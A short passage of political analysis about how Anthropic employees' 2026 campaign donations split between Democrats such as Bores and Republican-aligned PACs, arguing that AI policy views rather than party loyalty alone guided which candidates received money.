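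A critic can also point out that the tracker shows no employee donations to Cotton or Ricketts, Republicans who shared Anthropic's view on chips and were running in 2026, although it may not have included their campaigns. Employees could also help such Republicans by giving to Defending Our Values PAC. They gave it $105,000, slightly more than the $100,000 they gave directly to its Democratic counterpart, but very little compared with what they spent on Bores.

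The most likely explanation is that AI policy decided which Democrats received the money, and that most donors considered few candidates outside the party because of their political sympathies. Party loyalty alone would not have led Amodei's employees to spend so much in Manhattan when they could have given the money to Democrats in close House and Senate races. Brown's gift to the Senate Leadership Fund was much smaller but more partisan in purpose, because the fund exists to win Senate seats for Republicans whatever their views on AI.
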